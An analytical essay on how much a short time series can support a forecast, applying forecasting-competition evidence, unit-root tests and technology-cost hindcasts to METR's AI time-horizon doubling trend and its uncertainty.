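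Complex methods were not always less accurate. The best of the 31 methods on yearly data averaged the forecasts from Theta, ARIMA and a random forest, whose errors partly cancel, and had an error of 13.3%. The two most accurate entries overall in the M4 competition used machine learning, according to the review *Forecasting* (2020), but they learned from many series at once, which a forecaster with a single series can't do. Machine-learning methods that treated each series separately did poorly.

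Halving the slope reduces variance but adds some bias. Castle and colleagues found that growth of 3% a year with yearly shocks of 6% reproduces the main features of the M4 yearly data. In the random walk example, this is a drift of 0.5σ. At that drift, using half the estimated drift gives slightly better forecasts than using all of it when there are twelve observations. With 28 observations the full estimate is better, so halving probably worked in M4 partly because growth rates change over time.

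Close rankings in these competitions are unreliable. Castle and colleagues compared two similar methods, both of which halve the trend, on the 645 yearly series in M3. The first had an error of 16.0% and the second 16.1%. When they dropped the last year and repeated the test, the errors were 15.9% and 15.6%, which reversed the order. Since a test on 645 series couldn't reliably rank two similar methods, a hold-out test on one series can't either.

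*Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015), a broader review, found 97 comparisons in 32 papers. In the 25 papers with numerical results, complexity raised forecast error by 27% on average. But Green and Armstrong define a simple method as one its users can understand, and they expressly exclude the number of variables from that definition. The 27% figure is therefore little evidence of how many parameters a short series can support.

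### Animal populations

Ecologists face the same problem with yearly animal counts. In *Complexity is costly*, Ward, Holmes and colleagues (2014) collected 2,379 series of bird, mammal and fish populations, each with at least 25 consecutive observations. They held out the last five values of each series, fitted 49 models to the logarithms of the rest, and forecast the held-out values. To compare series of different variability, they divided the forecast errors by the average year-to-year change in the earlier data.

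For species without strong cycles, no method did much better than repeating the last value. The best alternatives were simple ARIMA models and generalized additive models, which fit a smooth curve, and these were at most slightly better. Even estimating an average trend helped little or not at all. Straight-line regression and neural networks were among the worst methods. Ward and colleagues think this is because these methods don't tie their forecasts to the last observation, so a forecast can start far from the current population.

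The exceptions were pink, sockeye and chum salmon, which have regular population cycles. ARIMA models forecast their populations better than repeating the last value did, and some of the more flexible methods also did well. The extra parameters were worth estimating because the cycles were strong compared with the noise.

Too simple a model can cause large errors when a series is short. Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula*, generated artificial series from known processes, some of them seasonal. With 24 monthly observations, or two seasonal cycles, automatic methods chose non-seasonal models and made their largest errors, even though the true model was among their candidates. With four or more cycles, automatic ARIMA was 21% to 24% more accurate on seasonal ARIMA data than TimesFM-3, a pretrained forecasting model from Google.

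### Do these results apply to AI trends?

Repeating the last value is a hard forecast to beat for many bird populations and economic series because they barely grow compared with their noise. In the example of twelve AI models, capability grows much faster relative to its noise, at 0.70 doublings per quarter with a scatter of 0.5. Even if all of the scatter consists of permanent shocks, the drift is 1.4σ, nearly three times the ratio in M4 and 4.6 times its own standard error, so a forecast of no change would be unreasonable.

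The objection is right about the growth rate, because a strong trend is worth estimating carefully. In simulations, Castle and colleagues compared Theta with an average of three methods that estimate growth more carefully. The average had a 16% smaller error with growth and noise typical of M4, and a 31% smaller error when they halved the noise. With growth of only 1% a year, the advantage was 4%. Halving slopes may not transfer to AI trends either. Starting from a five-hour time horizon in January 2026, half the recent growth rate in METR's data would have given about 13 hours by the end of the year. That is little more than the uncertain estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 a few weeks after the January starting point.

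But a strong slope does not make a bend in the trend any easier to estimate. The standard error of the bend depends on the scatter and the dates of the observations, so it is the same whether the series doubles every four months or every four years. For a dozen AI models, the evidence for a growth rate is overwhelming, but a change in that rate must still be large to stand out from the noise.

The poor record of regression lines in the animal study matters here too, because METR's trend is a regression line on a logarithmic scale. A random walk with drift, which starts its forecast from the newest AI model instead, needs no more parameters, so a shortage of data is no reason to prefer the line.

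## How wide should a forecast interval be when the trend comes from a few points?

When fitted to a short series, a trend line and a random walk with drift often give similar central forecasts but intervals of different widths. A dozen observations are rarely enough to tell which model is right.

### One forecast, two intervals

Without noise, a trend line with slope d and a random walk with drift d follow the same path, y₀ + dt. When there is noise and the parameters are known, the variance of the forecast error h steps ahead is σ² for the trend line and hσ² for the random walk, because only the random walk accumulates shocks. The textbook section *Stochastic and deterministic trends* fits both models to annual numbers of visitors to Australia. The estimated growth is 0.17 million visitors a year in both, but the prediction intervals are much wider for the random walk.

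The contrast is weaker when the forecaster has to estimate the growth rate. Sampson (1991) showed in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals* that the forecast variance then grows with the square of the forecast horizon in both models. But this result assumes that each model correctly describes its data. Clements and Hendry (2000) point out in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models* that at most one of the two can be right for a given series, so a forecaster needs to know how each performs when the other is true.

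The table shows their approach applied to twelve observations and a forecast four steps ahead. Errors are in units of σ, the standard deviation of a shock in the true process. The reported error is what the standard formulas typically give.

| True process | Model used | Reported error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend line | Trend line | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Trend line | Random walk | 3.45 | 1.73 |
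| Random walk | Random walk | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| Random walk | Trend line | 1.26 | 2.68 |

Using the wrong model distorts the width of the interval much more than it worsens the forecast. Fitting a random walk to trend-line data raises the actual error by 32% but makes the interval twice as wide as it should be. Fitting a trend line to a random walk raises the actual error by 15% but makes the interval less than half as wide as it should be.

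The trend line does so badly because a random walk leaves strongly autocorrelated residuals, which the usual standard error formula treats as independent. Clements and Hendry simulated random walks of 100 observations with growth of 2.5% per period and shocks of 5%. The reported standard error of the fitted slope averaged 0.043 percentage points, but the slopes' actual standard deviation was 0.515, twelve times as large. With twelve observations, the ratio is nearly four. The opposite mistake, fitting a random walk with drift to data that vary independently around a trend line, made the reported standard error about ten times too large in their simulations and would make it about 3.5 times too large with twelve observations.

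Real series may fit neither a trend line nor a random walk. When Clements and Hendry forecast UK national income from several dates between 1870 and 1993, the trend line's intervals were generally too narrow and the random walk's were too wide. The random walk gave better forecasts over 25 and 50 years, but the trend line did better over 75 and 100.

### Unit-root tests on short series

A series has a unit root if φ equals 1, as in a random walk. The usual check is the Dickey–Fuller test, which fits an autoregressive model and rejects a unit root if the estimate of φ is so far below 1 that a random walk would rarely produce it.

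Small samples bias the estimate of φ downwards, so the test needs a strict threshold. With twelve observations and a fitted trend, the estimate must be about 3.9 standard errors below 1 to reject a random walk at the 5% level. The standard error is about 0.3, so the estimate must be below roughly −0.2. Even if the series is a trend line with independent scatter, the average estimate is about −0.17, so the test will often fail to reject a random walk.

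Even in longer series, tests can often fail to detect that shocks fade. Arltová and Fedorová (2016), in *Selection of Unit Root Test on the Basis of Length*, simulated 3,000 series for each of 99 values of φ below 1 and counted how often several tests correctly rejected a unit root. With 25 observations, the augmented Dickey–Fuller test, which allows for extra autocorrelation, succeeded at most about 70% of the time, and only when φ was below 0.15. Once φ was above 0.3, it failed more than half the time. These series had no trend, and allowing for one further reduces a test's power (its chance of detecting that shocks fade). Even with 500 observations, power fell sharply when φ was above 0.9.

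Blough (1992), in *The Relationship between Power and Level for Generic Unit Root Tests*, proved that a fully general unit-root test can have no more power against any stationary alternative than its own false-positive rate. Adding tiny permanent shocks to a series whose shocks fade gives it a unit root but leaves it looking almost identical over the observed period. A test that rejects a unit root in the altered series at most 5% of the time can't reject one much more often in the original. Practical tests avoid this result only by assuming that the shocks have a fairly simple structure, which a dozen observations cannot confirm.

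Another common test, KPSS, starts from the opposite assumption, that the series is stationary around a level or trend. A short series may contain too little data for either test to reject its assumption, in which case both a random walk and a trend line remain possible.

A test that often picks the wrong model might still pick the better forecast. *Unit Root Tests are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models* (Diebold and Kilian, 1999) compared three strategies on simulated series of 25 to 1,000 observations: always use a random walk with drift, always fit an AR(1) around a trend, or use a Dickey–Fuller test to choose between them. Choosing with the test forecast at least about as well as always using the random walk in almost every case, and better when persistence was low or the series was long. When the series was short and persistence was high, the test rarely rejected the random walk,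 but this did little harm because the random walk usually forecast better.

In the small and moderate samples, the random walk beat the AR(1) model with a trend even when φ was 0.9 and the random walk was therefore the wrong model. The AR(1) model's estimate of φ was biased downward, but it was sometimes above 1, which made the forecast explode. When φ was 0.5, however, the AR(1) model beat the random walk throughout. *Unit roots in the Nelson-Plosser data* (1996) also found, using real data from fourteen annual US series, that models with a unit root regularly forecast better across a range of sample sizes and forecast horizons.

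Since the data can't show whether a random walk or a trend line is the right model, the choice should take into account the consequences of being wrong. A random walk often forecasts a persistent series better. When it is the wrong model, its interval is usually too wide, whereas a wrong trend line makes the forecast look more certain than it is. The random walk is therefore the safer default for setting an interval, unless there is good reason to think that most of the scatter is measurement error.

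### The interval for a random walk with drift

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) derives a forecast interval that allows for errors in the estimated drift and the estimated size of the shocks, and applies it to the logarithms of technology costs.

Suppose the forecaster has m past changes, and so m + 1 observations, the last of which is y_T. The estimated drift d̂ is the average change, and the forecast h steps ahead is

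y_T + hd̂

The actual value will be y_T + hd plus the sum of the next h shocks. Subtracting the forecast gives

error = h(d − d̂) + (sum of the next h shocks)

The estimated drift is an average of m changes, each with variance σ², so its own variance is σ²/m. Multiplying the error in the drift by h multiplies its variance by h², which makes the variance of the first term h²σ²/m. The second term has variance hσ². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up:

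variance of error = σ²(h + h²/m)

The h term inside the brackets comes from future shocks, and the h²/m term comes from not knowing the drift. The two are equal when h = m, so when the forecast horizon is longer than the period the data cover, uncertainty about the drift widens the interval more than future shocks do.

The forecaster doesn't know σ either. The usual estimate, σ̂, comes from the scatter of the m changes around their average:

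σ̂² = Σ(change − d̂)² / (m − 1)

If the shocks are normally distributed, (m − 1)σ̂²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, and it is independent of both d̂ and the future shocks. Dividing a standard normal variable by the square root of an independent chi-squared variable over its degrees of freedom gives a Student t variable. Therefore

error / (σ̂√(h + h²/m))

follows a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. Its variance is (m − 1)/(m − 3), which gives the mean squared error in units of σ̂²:

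((m − 1)/(m − 3)) × (h + h²/m)

The first factor accounts for not knowing the size of the shocks. It is 1.2 for twelve changes, 2 for five and 3 for four. With three changes it is infinite, because σ̂ is too often close to zero. Even with five changes, one forecaster in ten will get an estimate of σ that is about half its true value or less. The forecaster could not detect this error from the series, because the past changes would just look unusually regular.

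Suppose a forecaster uses five past changes to forecast five steps ahead. If the forecaster knew both the drift and σ, the 95% interval would extend 1.96 × √5, or 4.4 noise units, on either side of the forecast. If only the drift were unknown, h + h²/m would be 10 and the half-width would be 1.96 × √10, or 6.2. If σ were also unknown, the multiplier would rise to 2.78, from a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, and the half-width would be 8.8. Treating the estimates as exact would therefore make the interval half as wide as it should be.

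The table gives the 95% half-width in noise units. With estimated parameters, a noise unit is σ̂.

| Steps ahead | Parameters known | 12 past changes | 5 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 8.8 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 9.4 | 15.2 |

For a technology whose cost has yearly noise of 0.10 in natural logarithms, or about 10%, and whose parameters are known, the five-year interval runs from the central forecast divided by 1.5 to the central forecast times 1.5. The factor rises to 1.8 if the parameters are estimated from twelve past changes, and to 2.4 if they are estimated from five.

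*Linear Autoregression for Prediction*, a simulation study, supports the general point for a different family of models. The usual intervals were too narrow in small samples, but an interval that allowed for uncertainty in the parameters had close to the intended coverage even for short series. METR's published intervals include neither term in h + h²/m.

### Hindcasts for 53 technologies

The t distribution corrects for estimated parameters, but the interval is still reliable only if the model is right. According to *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998), intervals tend to be too narrow because forecasts of new data are often less accurate than the fit to old data suggests. Forecasters can measure this loss of accuracy with hindcasts, which are forecasts of already known outcomes made using only earlier data.

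A single short series allows very few hindcasts, so Farmer and Lafond pooled hindcasts from many series. They started with yearly costs of 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount. Many were industrial chemicals, but the set also included transistors, solar modules, milk and DNA sequencing. Many series had only 15 or 20 points.

For each technology, the study estimated the drift and noise from a window of five consecutive yearly changes, then forecast every later year up to 20 years ahead. Moving the window forward one year at a time and repeating the process produced 6,391 hindcasts. Dividing each error by the noise estimated in its own window made the errors comparable across steady and volatile technologies.

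The hindcasts overlap, so their errors are far from independent. Longer series also contribute many more hindcasts. The 79 yearly values for US milk alone account for 1,270, a fifth of the total. Farmer and Lafond found that giving every technology equal weight did not materially change the results. To allow for the overlap, they simulated many copies of the whole dataset, with the same series lengths, drifts and noise levels, and ran the same procedure on each. This showed how far the real errors could differ from the formula by chance.

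The mean squared errors grew with the forecast horizon h much as h + h²/m predicts, but they were about twice the predicted values at every horizon, so the intervals needed to be about 1.4 times as wide.

Farmer and Lafond explain the gap by autocorrelation between successive changes. In their extended model, part of each shock carries over into the next year's change:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = d + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

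where vₜ is a new shock. They set θ to 0.63 for all technologies, which makes the correlation between one year's change and the next about 0.45. (This θ is not the φ of an AR(1), because the carry-over lasts only one period.) With this value, the errors matched the model at forecast horizons from 1 to 20 years, and their distribution was close to the Student t. Adding the autocorrelation to the forecasts themselves improved their accuracy by only a few percent, so it matters mainly for the width of the interval.

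Setting θ = 0.63 raises the half-width of the forecast interval five steps ahead from 5.9 to about 7.6 noise units with twelve past changes, and from 8.8 to about 11.2 with five past changes. These widths are approximate and probably still too small, because positive autocorrelation also makes σ̂ too low on average.

The solar forecast in the same paper shows how much these allowances matter for unlikely outcomes. Farmer and Lafond estimated from 33 yearly changes up to 2013 that module prices fell by about 10% a year, with yearly noise of about 15%. They gave modules a roughly 5% chance of costing more in 2030 than in 2013. With the same figures but no autocorrelation, the chance is 1.3%, and it falls to 0.3% if the drift is also treated as exactly known.

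The meaning of θ is somewhat uncertain. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it reproduced the size of the hindcast errors, so the good match in size partly results from that choice. When they estimated θ from the individual series instead, the average was only about 0.25, and a model with that value did not fit the distribution of errors. If the true costs followed a plain random walk and each data point were an average over the year, the averaging alone would create a correlation of about 0.25 between successive changes, equivalent to a θ of 0.27, which is close to the average estimate. The rest of the 0.63 may therefore reflect something else, such as slowly changing growth rates. A θ of 0.63 still works as a correction to interval width for these data, but another set of series might need a different value.

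Forecast errors fell as the window grew from 4 to 16 yearly changes, by about as much as they would if each technology's drift and noise stayed constant. Frequent large changes in growth rates would have favoured shorter windows. The dataset contains some clear breaks in trend, but according to Farmer and Lafond they were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Beyond 16 changes, fewer than a third of the technologies had enough data to test.

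### How far the hindcasts generalise

Farmer and Lafond's selection of technologies probably makes progress look more predictable than it was at the time. They used each technology's whole history to judge whether it had improved, but a forecaster partway through could not have seen the rest of that history. A technology that got cheaper for six years and then more expensive for ten could be excluded, which would also remove its worst forecasts. The thirteen excluded series include crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose costs rose. Leaving out a random half of the remaining 53 made little difference, but that doesn't measure the effect of excluding the thirteen.

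At long forecast horizons, progress was also slightly slower than forecast. Up to 11 years ahead, this bias was small enough to be due to chance. Beyond 11 years, there was evidence of a real bias, though it came from fewer technologies.

Farmer and Lafond expect, however, that cleaner measurements would make progress look more predictable. The cost data ignore improvements in quality, although a television from the end of the series is much better than one from the beginning. Some series also record prices instead of costs.

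Nearly all the series measure the cost of making a product, while AI capability measures track what a system can do. The fastest-improving technology in the dataset was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by a factor of 2.3 a year, while METR's 131-day doubling time means that AI time horizons grow almost sevenfold a year. Across the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also had larger yearly shocks, roughly in proportion. A fast trend is therefore no reason to expect a narrow interval, but AI is too far outside the range of the data for us to estimate the interval's width from this relationship.

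### Adding production to the forecast

A forecaster might hope to narrow the interval by predicting from the cause of the trend instead of from time. The best-known attempt is the experience curve, or Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested it on 51 of the 53 technologies, using the same hindcast method, in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*

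Their model makes each year's change in log cost proportional to that year's change in log cumulative production, plus a shock. If X is the yearly change in log cumulative production, the variance of the forecast error is

σ²(h + (sum of future X)² / (sum of past X²))

The first term is the same as before, because shocks to cost still accumulate. The second is the error from estimating how strongly cost responds to production. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate r, the second term becomes (hr)²/(mr²) = h²/m, as in the forecast based on time alone, so the production data do not improve the forecast.

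Experience curves did only slightly better than the simple trend in the hindcasts, even though Lafond and colleagues gave them the true future production figures, which no real forecaster would have. Cumulative production grew at a nearly constant rate, because each year adds only a modest share to the running total, which smooths out good and bad years. By the paper's approximation, if production grows by 10% a year with 10% noise, cumulative production has noise of only about 2%. For solar modules, the two methods gave almost identical forecasts and intervals.

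Autocorrelation again widened the errors. Lafond and colleagues set the autocorrelation parameter to 0.19 for all technologies, the average of the estimates from the individual series. A value nearer 0.4 seemed to fit the distribution of forecast errors better, but the best value changed with the length of the window and the forecast horizon, which indicates that the model is incomplete. The series also came from published studies of experience curves, and such studies probably favour technologies that follow one.

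An experience curve can narrow the interval if production has grown unevenly, because having both fast and slow years makes it easier to estimate how cost responds to production. Unlike a time trend, it can also be used to estimate what would happen to costs if production sped up. That estimate assumes that production causes costs to fall, and Lafond and colleagues stress that the correlation between them does not establish this.

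## How many observations does an AI capability trend rest on?

The interval formula for a random walk with drift requires the number of past changes. For METR's trend, that number depends on the eleven frontier models, not on the tasks and runs used to measure them, and the eleven probably amount to fewer than eleven independent observations.

### From task runs to a trend line

METR first times software engineers on each task, typically over about four attempts in all, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (an average on a logarithmic scale) as the task's length. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

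AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. If p is the probability that a model completes a task of length t,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The parameter β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the time horizon is

H = 2^(α/β)

Suppose β is 0.6 and H is five hours. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by 45%, so the model completes 65% of tasks that take a person two and a half hours and 35% of those that take ten. Its 80% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about an hour.

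In the last step, METR plots log H against release date and fits a straight line through the frontier models. Each model contributes one point to the fit, however many tasks METR tested it on.

### More tasks, fewer models

METR gives these figures for the suite before and after the January 2026 update.

| | Earlier suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
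| Long tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Models with estimates | 33 | 14 |
| Frontier models | 17 | 11 |
| Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, minutes (95% interval) | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |
| Doubling time since 2023, days (95% interval) | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |

METR removed 15 tasks from its suite, kept 155 and added 73. It revised the definition or human completion time of 53 of the tasks it kept. It did not retest models that had been far from the frontier or were no longer public. Retesting GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required large changes to the software that lets a model use tools, so the 196-day doubling time since 2019 combines estimates from the old suite for these three models with estimates from the new suite for later ones.

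The tasks are not independent, because they belong to 79 families and a model that fails one task in a family will often fail the others. METR therefore weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks. Repeated attempts at the same task are even more correlated. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts were independent, a model would have all successes or all failures on about 60% of tasks. The actual share was 83%. With a correlation of 0.5 between attempts, six attempts would be worth only 1.7 independent ones.

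Tasks that a model always or never completes reveal little about where its 50% point lies, and few tasks fall in between for recent models. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours in METR's data. Claude Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably and another ten some of the time, and it never solved the remaining five.

The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 has since fallen slightly, from 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) to 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file as of October 2026. Estimates also changed when METR ran the old tasks on new evaluation software. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes, and that for GPT-4o fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes.

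### A worked example with six models

METR's comparison of the two suites includes new estimates for six models that each had the longest time horizon in the comparison when they came out. The last column shows how far each estimate is from a least-squares line fitted to all six.

| Model | Release | Time horizon, minutes | Distance from line, doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | +0.74 |
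| GPT-4 (later version) | November 2023 | 3.6 | −0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 60 | −0.37 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | +0.27 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | +0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | +0.05 |

The line's doubling time is 137 days, compared with METR's 131 from its full set and 151 (about five months) from the endpoints alone. The central estimate therefore does not depend much on having every model, but it is imprecise. Its standard 95% interval, which treats the six models as independent, runs from 106 to 192 days. The endpoint estimate is also imprecise, since METR's intervals for the two time horizons imply a range of about 123 to 196 days, without allowing for shocks to progress.

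The early models have the most influence on the estimated doubling time. In a least-squares slope, a point's weight is proportional to its distance from the average date, and four of these six dates fall in 2025. Removing any one of the 2025 models changes the doubling time by less than three days. Removing the March 2023 version of GPT-4 lowers the doubling time to 112 days, and removing the November version raises it to 151.

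Those two influential points are versions of the same model, and METR measured both on the same short tasks. If both estimates were half a doubling too low, the true doubling time on these six models would be 150 days instead of 137.

METR's earlier suite had put the two versions of GPT-4 at 5.4 and 8.5 minutes. Using just those two figures in the six-model calculation raises the doubling time from 137 to 161 days, and using the earlier estimates for all six models raises it to 172. New estimates for two versions of a 2023 model therefore account for nearly three quarters of the change in the growth rate, and new estimates for the 2025 models account for less than a third.

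### Why related models count for less

An effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise estimate. It is smaller here than the number of models because later models can inherit the advances of earlier ones. Four of the six models above come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. In the extreme case where models came in pairs with identical deviations from the trend, eleven models would be equivalent to about five or six independent observations, and the standard error of the slope would be about 40% larger than the usual formula gives.

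Including only record-setting models makes the points depend on each other in another way. A model whose estimate is too high by chance stays in the series and can keep the next model out, while one whose estimate is too low may be left out itself. The choice of statistical method can also change which models qualify, so Nguyen and Fithian draw a separate frontier for each method. When growth is fast, later models soon beat a lucky record, so the effect on the slope is probably small.

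A trend line describes the six models better than a random walk does if the scatter around the line is mostly measurement error. METR's intervals imply a typical measurement error of about 0.5 doublings per model, and the scatter is 0.66 doublings. If measurement errors were independent and nothing else caused scatter, six models would scatter at least that much about one time in seven, so the estimates are compatible with perfectly steady progress. They are also compatible with quite uneven progress, because some of the measurement error may be shared by all the models. Shared error would not add to the scatter, so measurement would explain less of the 0.66.

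### What METR's interval leaves out

METR calculated its interval of 107 to 161 days with a bootstrap that resamples at three levels. It draws task families at random with replacement, so one family may appear three times and another not at all. It then draws tasks within each family, followed by runs of each task.

Every draw uses the same models and release dates, so the interval does not account for the chance that an important training method might have arrived six months later or that a company might have held back a release.

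METR's interval corresponds to a standard error of 0.29 doublings per year. For a rough calculation of how much wider it could be, suppose that progress also has permanent shocks with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings per year, so that a typical good year leaves the time horizon about 40% longer than an average year would. Over the 2.7 years from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, such shocks would add a standard error of about 0.33 to the slope of a fitted line. The combined standard error is 0.44, which widens the interval to roughly 100 to 190 days. More tasks cannot reduce the error from shocks, so even a perfect task suite would leave an interval of 106 to 171 days. The value of 0.5 is an assumption, and eleven models are too few to estimate it well.

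### Errors that all models share

Because every model attempts the same tasks, a mistake in the human times affects all the time horizons together. Suppose that

measured log₂ H = true log₂ H + c + g × (true log₂ H) + noise

The constant c does not affect the slope, but an error that grows with task length multiplies the slope by 1 + g. If g were 0.1, the error would shorten the estimated doubling time by 9%.

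ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but the individual time horizons were less stable. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened their intervals by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Even if the correction for failed attempts were 28% for GPT-4 and 47% for Claude Opus 4.5, the doubling time between those two endpoints would fall only from 151 to 147 days.

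If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which is untested, the error would grow with task length. Stronger people finish sooner, so long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical engineer, and METR would be underestimating growth. If the true time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 were twice the measured one and GPT-4's were correct, the doubling time between these endpoints would be 131 days instead of 151. But METR uses expert estimates instead of measured times for most of the long tasks, and these could be too high, in which case METR would be overestimating growth. If the true time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 were half the measured one, the doubling time would be 179 days.

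The choice of tasks has changed the slope more than the human times did. The doubling time since 2023 fell by 21%, from 165 days with the old suite to 131 with the new one. The new figure is just inside the earlier interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR points out that this interval assumes an entirely new set of tasks, and more than two thirds of the new suite came from the old one. The shift is therefore more surprising than it would be if all the tasks were new, although the sets of models also differed somewhat. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. In that case both figures can be right, as growth rates for different mixtures of software tasks, and a forecaster has to decide which mixture is closer to the work in question.

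### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Under METR's logistic curve, each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve, the same for all 26 AI models in their data, that can rise steeply in some places and slowly in others. The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 25-minute tasks were barely harder for the models than 3-minute tasks.

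Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. About three of the six and a half doublings between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 lie below 30 minutes.

Time horizons in the flat stretch are also hard to determine, because a small change in estimated ability produces a large change in minutes. The new method substantially changed the estimates for six models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's 95% intervals. This is a problem for the trend since 2023, because GPT-4 is in this range and its two versions strongly influence the slope.

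Nguyen and Fithian tested the method by repeatedly fitting it to four fifths of the task families and predicting results on the rest. Their method did better than a version of METR's method on all twelve accuracy measures. Much of the gain came from models in the 2-to-15-minute range, and for most individual models the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Nguyen and Fithian's approach also gives each AI model an ability score that does not depend on human time. After a linear rescaling, these scores match the logarithms of METR's time horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be a good record of a steady rise in ability on its tasks, even where its minutes are a poor guide to task length. Extending the scale is risky because Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship between human time and difficulty must stay the same for tasks longer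 than those in the current suite. If difficulty again rises little with human time over some range of longer tasks, time horizons could grow quickly without much change in what models can do, while if it rises steeply, steady improvement would look like a slowdown.

### METR's November 2026 estimate

METR needed longer tasks because the January suite was close to saturation. Using a new suite that includes tasks far longer than any in the old one, Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months (110 days). This is within January's interval of 107 to 161 days, but near its fast end.

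The agreement is some evidence that growth has continued at a similar rate on a different set of tasks. But Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimated. Because the suite extends the scale mainly with these estimates, an error that grows with task length could affect the new doubling time more than the old one. Cotra raises a different difficulty, that projects taking weeks often divide into shorter pieces that several people could do in parallel, so the time one person needs may no longer measure how hard the project is.

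METR also added tasks that call for judgment: designing new AI evaluations, which METR's staff then scored, and grading philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models graded arguments less well than people did. Models did improve at evaluation design, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" with Claude Opus 5.5. But two ratings on a verbal scale cannot give a growth rate, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

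### Time horizons on real work

A steady trend on METR's tasks may not describe ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with data OpenAI and Google have published on AI use inside their own companies. The benchmark side of the comparison uses 80% time horizons on METR's scale, converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rather than taken directly from METR's tests.

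For the same models, the converted figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A second comparison used the estimated frontier on September 1, 2026. Its converted time horizon was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply real-work time horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. (Faisal gives Naam's adjusted figure for OpenAI as 16 minutes.)

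Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found a gap in the same direction, with its models doing worse on tasks assigned by employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. People disagree about what the difference means.

A constant gap would change the trend's level but not its slope. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 33-fold difference is a delay of about 18 months. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening. His evidence is that OpenAI's internal 80% time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart or the AI 2027 scenario implies. If the gap kept widening, the benchmark's growth rate would be the wrong one for forecasting real work.

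Four months is a short period for judging a slope, since METR's doubling time implies only 1.1 doublings in that time. If the estimates at each end had independent errors of 0.5 doublings, the change between them would have an error of 0.7, so chance could plausibly produce a measurement of no growth even if METR's trend held. Employees may also hand over harder work as models improve, which would hold down the measured success rate.

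Naam responds in an addendum to three criticisms of the comparison. The first two are that the Epoch index may not be the best measure and that Anthropic, whose internal data Naam could mostly not use, may be far ahead. The third is that some tasks may be impossible for current models, which could matter a great deal at an 80% success rate. If no model could complete a fifth of the tasks that employees assign, however short they are, then no model could reach 80% at any task length. With the β of 0.6 used earlier, making 10% of tasks impossible shortens the 80% time horizon by a factor of 2.2, 15% shortens it by a factor of 5, and 19% is enough to produce the whole 33-fold gap. The same 19% would shorten a 50% time horizon by a factor of only about 1.7. Comparing internal and benchmark results at both success rates would therefore help to distinguish the effect of impossible tasks from a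 general weakness on real work.

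## Can a short series tell exponential growth from acceleration or levelling off?

METR's straight line on a logarithmic chart assumes exponential growth. If progress were levelling off, the points would bend below the line, and if the growth rate were rising, they would bend above it. Long-range forecasts depend mostly on this bend, which a dozen points determine much less precisely than the slope.

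### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

The usual model of growth towards a ceiling is the logistic curve. If L is the ceiling and k the initial growth rate, a quantity y grows at the rate

k × y × (1 − y/L)

While y is far below L, the last factor is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. The solution is

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

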